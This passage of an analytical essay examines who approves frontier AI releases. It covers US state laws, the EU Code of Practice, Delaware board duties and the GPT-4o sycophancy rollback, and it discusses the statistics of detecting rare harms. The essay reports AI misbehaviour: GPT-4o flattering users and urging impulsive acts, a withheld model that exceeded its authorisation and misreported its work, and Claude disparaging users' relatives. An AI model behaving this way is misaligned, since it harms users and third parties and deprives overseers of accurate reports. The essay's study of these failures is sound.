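These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, two of which concern approval. One is reviewing its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. The other is using internal governance to ensure that staff follow the framework. Lawmakers assumed that somebody decides, but a company could assign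 the decision to a product manager and satisfy both items by describing that arrangement.

California law still requires a company to "comply with" its own framework. If the framework says a board committee must approve every model above a certain capability threshold, an executive who skipped the vote could put the company in breach of the law as well as its own policy. However, the company could also change the framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so it could drop the committee's vote, release the model the next day and tell the public weeks later.

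A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report does not have to name the person who approved the release. The company describes in its framework how it decides which modifications are substantial enough to need a report, so an update that staff call minor may avoid both disclosure and internal review.

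Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. They also exempted assessments of internally used models from public disclosure. Developers instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

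SB 53's whistleblower provisions give directors a right to some information. A large developer must let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. These quarterly updates only inform directors, and could easily arrive after the release that worried the employee.

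### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the Act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). From January 2027, large developers must publish a framework and review it at least yearly. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Lawmakers dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

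New York's Department of Financial Services could still specify more precisely who is responsible, because it can write detailed rules under the Act. The department already requires many banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer. That officer and the company's highest-ranking executive must sign a yearly statement on whether the company has complied with the department's cybersecurity rules. A similar rule for AI developers would make named people answerable for the framework, but it would not necessarily let them decide whether to release a model.

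Of the three laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. Each large developer must be audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones, the same structure as New York's.

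An audit could make an approval rule harder to evade. If a framework required the chief executive and a safety officer to approve each release, an auditor could look for both signatures and question any update released without them. But the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company whose framework let the product team approve everything could pass the same audit. A company that fears failing an audit therefore has a reason to write a weaker rule.

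### Harm from a single incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies those last words to deaths and injuries as well as property, which seems a more natural reading than applying them to property alone.

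The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision
- escaping the control of its developer or user

Like OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, this definition excludes the popular assistant. It would also exclude a chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 200 people in separate conversations over a year. That is four times the minimum number of deaths, but each death would be a separate incident, and bad advice isn't on the list. Other laws, such as product liability law, may give the victims' families a remedy, but they would not require the company to assess this danger in its framework before release.

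Some gradual harms are harder to classify. Suppose a model working without supervision steals $200 from each of six million people over several months, for a total of $1.2 billion. Theft is on the list, so whether this harm qualifies depends on whether six million thefts count as one incident. An earlier draft of the bill would have covered a connected series of thefts more clearly, because it counted losses from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. That draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, so lawmakers later lowered the minimum number of victims but also narrowed which harms could be added together.

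New York and Illinois follow California's approach to catastrophic risk, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds the same exclusions in all three laws. One exclusion covers information that is already publicly available in a similar form. In California, the public source must be something "other than a foundation model", the broad class of AI models that includes those behind chatbots. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot, which rules out a common version of the marginal risk argument, that releasing a model adds little risk when rival models already provide the same information.

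Lawmakers had a practical reason to define harm narrowly, since a company can plan for a cyberattack or a weapon more easily than for every way a product might disappoint its users. But the definition may also enter federal law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill with the same figures of 50 people and 1 billion dollars. Under the bill, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The threshold that states use to decide what companies must disclose would then also determine which models the government could stop. The bill would also override some state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bipartisan support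 for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching them. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, must show by other means that it complies.

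The chapter divides responsibility for risk into four roles and describes an arrangement that would satisfy the Commission:

- *Oversight*: a board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages risk.
- *Ownership*: executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their work creates.
- *Support and monitoring*: an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners and checks on them.
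- *Assurance*: internal auditors, or outside reviewers where appropriate, inform the oversight body whether the system works.

The head of product might therefore own the risks of a launch he or she wants to make. This could bias the executive's judgement, but it prevents him or her from treating safety as another department's problem. The independent monitor and the auditors are there to catch any bias.

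A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable under criteria it has already set. The code does not specify who makes that finding. Its provisions on risk ownership suggest that an executive does, with the board's committee able to question the decision, so the code requires board oversight but not board approval. It also requires a better record than SB 53 does, because by the time the company releases the model, it must normally send the EU's AI Office a report that includes its reasons for finding the risk acceptable.

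European law also covers a wider range of harms. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's "reach" and its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm need not reach a minimum number of deaths or come from a single incident. Under the code, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, which could include damage to public mental health or democratic processes. To decide which of these are systemic, it can consider whether a harm grows with the number of users or would be hard to reverse.

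Under this approach, a company could treat the assistant that slightly worsens its users' judgement as a systemic risk. But the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and an older, weaker assistant might flatter its users just as much. The company also identifies the first set of risks itself, and might reasonably leave out a harm it has no way to measure.

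### What Delaware law expects of directors

OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial businesses are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe their companies. Directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee the company, but only if they act in bad faith.

The rule comes from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and thought the case against the directors was weak, because the company had made real efforts to follow the law. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to them.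 Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A board breaches this duty if it makes no effort to set up a reporting system, or sets one up and consciously ignores what it reveals.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after listeria contamination killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings for years, but board minutes recorded no discussion of them. The Delaware Supreme Court held that these facts, if true, could show bad faith, and let the case continue. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations in general. The court found this insufficient because food safety was "mission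 critical" and the board needed its own way of monitoring it.

The Boeing case followed two crashes of 737 MAX aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021, Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue claims against the directors. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors relied on whatever managers chose to tell them. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity problem and did not properly investigate the aircraft. The court thought these facts could show both that the board had no reporting system and that it ignored a warning. The Blue Bell and Boeing cases both settled before trial, so neither court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

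The judges did not require directors in either case to approve each batch of ice cream or each aircraft design. Courts avoid second-guessing business decisions that directors make honestly and with adequate information. If a board ensures that a committee discusses safety regularly and that staff must report serious problems to it, the directors will probably have met the duty, even if they never vote on a release and a model later causes harm.

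Model safety is presumably as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. Toner says that in 2022 OpenAI's non-profit board learned of a major launch from social media. A Delaware board that learned of a launch this way would have trouble showing that it had an adequate reporting system.

The duty is less useful against harms that involve no lawbreaking, because Delaware's courts have mostly applied it to companies that broke the law and have been reluctant to extend it to ordinary business risks. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the company itself had acted illegally. SB 53 may therefore strengthen directors' duties indirectly. Once the law requires a company to follow its own framework, a board with no way to learn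 whether it does so is at greater risk of a lawsuit, though not over slow harms that the framework doesn't cover.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Both companies are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. This makes it easier for directors to defend delaying a profitable model.

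Delaware's statute does not oblige directors to delay a release. Directors meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of personal conflicts and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. A member of the public harmed by a model cannot sue to enforce the balance. Shareholders can, but only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company such as Anthropic, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less than 2%. OpenAI has promised two attorneys general that its directors will consider only the mission in safety decisions, which is stricter than what the statute requires.

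This arrangement does not require a board to vote on releases. The directors still have the oversight duty described in *Caremark*, and they can delegate release decisions to an executive, as they could in an ordinary corporation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to adopt:

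1. Controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for dangerous abilities and attempts to get into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor that assesses the controls.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn the measures into law "over time". They also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which may cause legal difficulties. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination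 to slow AI development.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the board committee must also make sure the company fixes the problems reported to the committee. The reports would give OpenAI's directors a source of information besides the chief executive. But the accord doesn't give the committee a vote before a release. It also doesn't set a common test method, so one company's auditor could accept controls that another's would reject.

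The companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. By the end of that month, each was to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They promised minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who would assess them. They made a looser commitment on boards, that each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the same date to review its compliance, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

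Those meetings could have legal consequences even though the accord is voluntary. Shareholders who bring an oversight claim in Delaware often struggle to prove that directors knew of a problem. If an auditor warned the committee that the company's controls were failing and the directors did nothing, the auditor's report could prove that they knew.

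## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a routine change that was withdrawn

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval.

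### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI gave a short explanation on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a much fuller one on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. Staff watched users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, to reduce its flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

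The fault came from training. OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, scoring the model's answers on measures such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update it added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

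When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### What the tests measured

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful. OpenAI eventually chose one that staff called HH. OpenAI's second account and the Times investigation together give a fairly full picture of the evidence on HH before launch.

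| Evidence | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Answers to prepared questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test, which compares versions on a small number of real users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and how often people came back | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
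| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff's impressions from talking to the model | Some said it felt slightly off |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, so the case for release was not as strong as three favourable results against one vague doubt would suggest. OpenAI had both trained and tested the model partly on users' ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well in such a test, so the good result did little to rule out that fault.

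OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

The Times account describes a clearer warning than OpenAI's does. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In the Times, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH "off", and three employees said it had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem by name but did not record it as a test result. In that case, whoever approved the launch may have received a milder warning than the testers meant to give.

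### Who chose to launch

OpenAI has not named the person who made the decision. It wrote that "we" had to choose whether to hold back the update based on testers' subjective impressions, and that "we decided to launch" because users had responded well. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, according to the Times investigation. In its summary of the Times report, the technology news site The Decoder attributes the approval to "management", but that wording is its own. Sam Altman announced the update on social media the day it finished rolling out, which shows that he knew about it but not that he approved it. Neither OpenAI's accounts nor the Times investigation mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board in connection with the decision.

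The people in charge of the product most likely weighed the evidence and relied on the numbers. They also had a reason to favour those numbers, because by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success for the product team, and a flattering model raises that rate.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had found the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a system outage. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results override the vibe checks.

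The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. "Slightly off" gives an approver very little to act on, and a company that stopped every update because someone disliked its tone would rarely improve its product. But instead of launching or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have kept the A/B test running while the testers worked out what was bothering them.

### Why no rule sent the update upward

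Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was nine days old when the rollout began. The update apparently crossed none of the framework's capability thresholds, and the framework's criteria leave out gradual harm. OpenAI's other safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop releases. The Model Behavior team could object to a launch, but the process did not let it block one.

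The update also looked ordinary. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and expected this one to be "fairly subtle".

A rule based on who may use a release would also have missed this update, because the 500 million users already had access. A rule based on audience size would have caught it, but also every other change to the default model.

The disagreement could have served as a narrower trigger. If the staff responsible for a model's behaviour object and the product team still wants to launch, someone whose success does not depend on usage figures could decide. Such disputes are probably much rarer than updates, so the rule would cause little delay. But a product team could avoid the rule by pressing testers to soften their objections.

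### What is known about harm to users

OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company said this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It did not report any injuries or estimate how many people had acted on the model's responses.

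Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These findings are serious, but they do not measure the effect of the April update, which lasted about five days. They also do not prove that ChatGPT caused the crises, since some people may have turned to it because they were already unwell.

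Lawsuits allege a more direct link between GPT-4o and harm:

- The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him instead of stopping him. He had begun discussing suicide with it in March, before the update. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* notes that a trial still has to test their claims.
- Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that GPT-4o turned a manic episode in 2025 into a delusion lasting weeks and pushed him to attempt suicide, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026).
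- Kristie Carrier alleges that ChatGPT validated her daughter Alice's suicidal thoughts over 18 months, until Alice's death in July 2025.

IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports at least 18 related suits in a coordinated Californian proceeding. The wider litigation centres on the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, before which OpenAI allegedly compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. The cases may therefore reveal little about the April update, even if the plaintiffs win. More evidence may come from the states. Eight attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

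### Behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch

OpenAI's most important promise in May 2025 was to treat behaviour problems, including invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each release, but did not say who would give the approval. It also committed to blocking launches because of testers' impressions or imperfect measurements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Its other promises included an early testing phase for volunteers and notice of even subtle updates, because "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

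OpenAI began measuring sycophancy within months. It scored GPT-5's answers during training and used the scores to teach the model to flatter less. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on a test of prepared conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, the GPT-5 model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

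OpenAI then added tests for related problems, covering emotional reliance and conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. It also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update of 3 October 2025, described in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI said it expected future models to discourage over-reliance too, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*.

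OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work, which is the clearest evidence that behaviour can now stop a launch. OpenAI planned to find the root cause and keep the same base model, with further training to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Her remark suggests that OpenAI still weighs bad behaviour against a model's benefits.

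OpenAI went ahead with a more routine update despite a worse result on a safety test. On 6 August 2026, it replaced ChatGPT's default models. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of messages from the new GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the update, calls this a statistically significant decline. The company said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm during online tests, and promised to investigate the difference after launch.

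OpenAI had better grounds for this launch than for the one in April 2025. The simulations were made difficult on purpose and do not represent ordinary use, and OpenAI used the online tests to check for harmful replies, not only to measure whether users liked the model. But a small online test can easily miss a rare problem, and OpenAI had promised that good online results would not automatically outweigh a warning. That promise did not require it to block every model that did worse on one test, so the launch did not clearly break the promise, but it does show how much discretion the approver kept.

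The same document has no section on sycophancy, although the GPT-5 document had one. OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the result. It has been more consistent about announcing small changes, and its *Safety* page lists a separate publication for an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October 2026.

### Whether a quick withdrawal is enough

OpenAI corrected this update quickly, which is one argument for leaving such decisions to teams. It reduced the flattery about three days after the rollout began and had restored an older version after about five. A board vote might well have changed nothing, because the directors would have read a summary of mostly good results. Some faults also appear only when many people use a model, as the OpenAI researcher Hannah Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. On this view, a company should let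 teams release whatever they can undo and put its effort into noticing faults sooner.

The version that OpenAI restored is a problem for this argument. OpenAI called it more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* dates the restored version to November 2024, but the Times reporters' account is probably more reliable because they interviewed many of the staff and can explain the choice.

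If the Times is right, OpenAI removed the obviously flattering version within days but left a milder one as the default for months. It adjusted the milder version's system prompt, but later acknowledged that such changes have less effect than training. People quickly noticed when the chatbot praised soggy cereal, but slight flattery is harder to notice, so a team is less likely to recognise the fault and withdraw the update.

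GPT-4o also became harder to withdraw over time. OpenAI meant to retire it when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, but users found the new model cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to Particle News' *OpenAI refines GPT-5 after backlash*. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy, as Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*. Users may have grown attached to GPT-4o partly because it agreed with them so much. If so, its sycophancy made it harder to withdraw.

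OpenAI had business reasons to keep those users happy. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year.

Some effects also outlast any withdrawal. If a user had left a job that weekend because ChatGPT encouraged it, restoring the old model on Monday would not have returned the job. People who never used the model can be harmed too. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that her former partner used GPT-4o to write clinical-looking reports portraying her as disturbed and dangerous, and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. These events allegedly continued for months after the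 April update was withdrawn, so they are not evidence of what that update did. But if the allegations are true, removing the model could not have recalled the reports or restored her reputation.

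## Why small harms to many people are hard to measure before release

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. A subtler fault, like the one that costs each user of the imaginary assistant 25 dollars a year, is hard to find before release. The harm may affect very few users, appear after the test has ended, or reach people who never use the product. The company may also have no unexposed group to compare with the users.

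### Harm that strikes few users

Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with a new model and find no harmful replies. The true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.3%. If the rate is r, the chance that n separate conversations all avoid a harmful reply is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a product with ten million conversations a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 harmful replies daily. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, testers would need three million conversations with no harmful replies.

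The imaginary assistant causes a mistake in about one conversation in a thousand, so a test of 1,000 conversations would contain no mistakes 37% of the time. The chance of missing the problem is higher still if testers don't recognise every mistake they see.

Companies can find more faults by deliberately testing difficult cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 91% of the time, up from 77%, in a test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. But an approver cannot work out from error rates on such hard cases how many people a model will harm.

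The same publication estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress in a given week. The numbers in the last column are based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
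| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. These figures measure distress among users, which ChatGPT may have caused, relieved or not affected. OpenAI called them initial estimates that could change materially. It returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* but gave no newer estimate.

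Now suppose a new model would raise the 0.15% rate by a tenth, to 0.165%. To detect the rise, OpenAI could compare a group using the old model with a group using the new one. Each group would need about

16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

people, where p is the original rate and δ is the change. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of δ and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The 16 is a rounding of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With p = 0.0015 and δ = 0.00015, the answer is about 1.07 million people per group. Among 800 million users, the same rise would mean about 120,000 more people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

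Detecting a change in an average score, such as the average on a loneliness questionnaire, takes far fewer people. The formula becomes 16/d², where d is the change in the average, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally differ.

| What the two groups are compared on | Change to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| A rate of 0.15% | Relative rise of 10% | 1.07 million |
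| A rate of 0.15% | Relative rise of 5% | 4.26 million |
| An average score | 0.1 standard deviations | 1,600 |
| An average score | 0.05 standard deviations | 6,400 |

Counting errors make rare events even harder to measure. OpenAI uses a detection system to find distressed users, and it accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 real cases and about 5,000 other people. A 10% rise in real cases would increase total flags by only 2%, and detecting that increase would take about 5.6 million people in each group. Asking experts instead would not remove the uncertainty, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

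Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude after release, between 12 and 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusion. This appeared in 0.076% of conversations, so a test of 1,000 conversations would contain fewer than one case on average. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 cases daily.

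The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. They found signs that users' beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably a lower bound, since a person who regrets following bad advice may never come back to say so. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels.

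### Harm that appears after the test ends

A student who lets an AI assistant write every essay may get good marks for years before discovering that she cannot write a report at work. No company would delay a launch long enough to observe that, but even a few weeks of observation can change a test's results.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had altered the model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from one that avoided a personal relationship with the user to one that strongly sought one. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the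 twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

Participants grew sadder when their conversations ended, by about 1.9 points a week across all versions and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. They were becoming more attached to the chatbot even as its appeal faded, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health. A one-day test would have found the initial appeal but missed what changed over the following weeks. However, much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, so the prospect of losing access may have caused some of it.

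A test made up of separate conversations can also end too soon to reveal a harm. OpenAI explained in a May 2026 post that a request may look harmless until it is read alongside what the same user wrote in an earlier chat. In rare, serious cases, the company now gives ChatGPT short notes on earlier warning signs, and it also tests the model on linked conversations. These changes should help with suicide and violence, which the notes cover, but the notes do not cover a gradual loss of judgement.

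A dispute over ChatGPT's protections for teenagers shows how the length of a test can affect its result. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts, before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. The testers answered that they had linked some accounts for long enough. They did get alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so testing only new accounts would have led to a different conclusion than testing only old ones.

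### Harm to people who never use the product

Some of the people an assistant affects never talk to it. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote series of romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged. Some users later regretted this. The people who received the messages or lost the relationship appeared in the data only as the user described them.

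Surveying users would not solve this problem and could make the harm look like a benefit. In voluntary user feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. For example, a user may be pleased with a message that manipulates someone else.

When people compete, an AI assistant can harm those who don't use it, even if it gives no bad advice. Suppose an assistant writes such polished job applications that employers start rejecting plainer ones. Applicants who use the assistant would report that it works, while equally qualified people who don't use it would lose interviews without knowing why. To measure this harm, the company would have to study applicants who don't use its assistant, or study employers' choices.

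### No unexposed group to compare with

When a company changes its default model for everyone at once, it can compare users only with their own earlier behavior, and many other things may have changed since. Sharma and colleagues examined user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that potentially harmful conversations became more common, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models might have caused the rise, but different people might also have started sending feedback, or users might have come to trust AI with more personal matters. If a random group had kept the old models, the researchers could have told these explanations apart.

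Comparing users with non-users is not much better, because people choose whether to use AI. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a third of the participants had already used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. If such people are lonelier than others, they may have sought out a chatbot because they were lonely.

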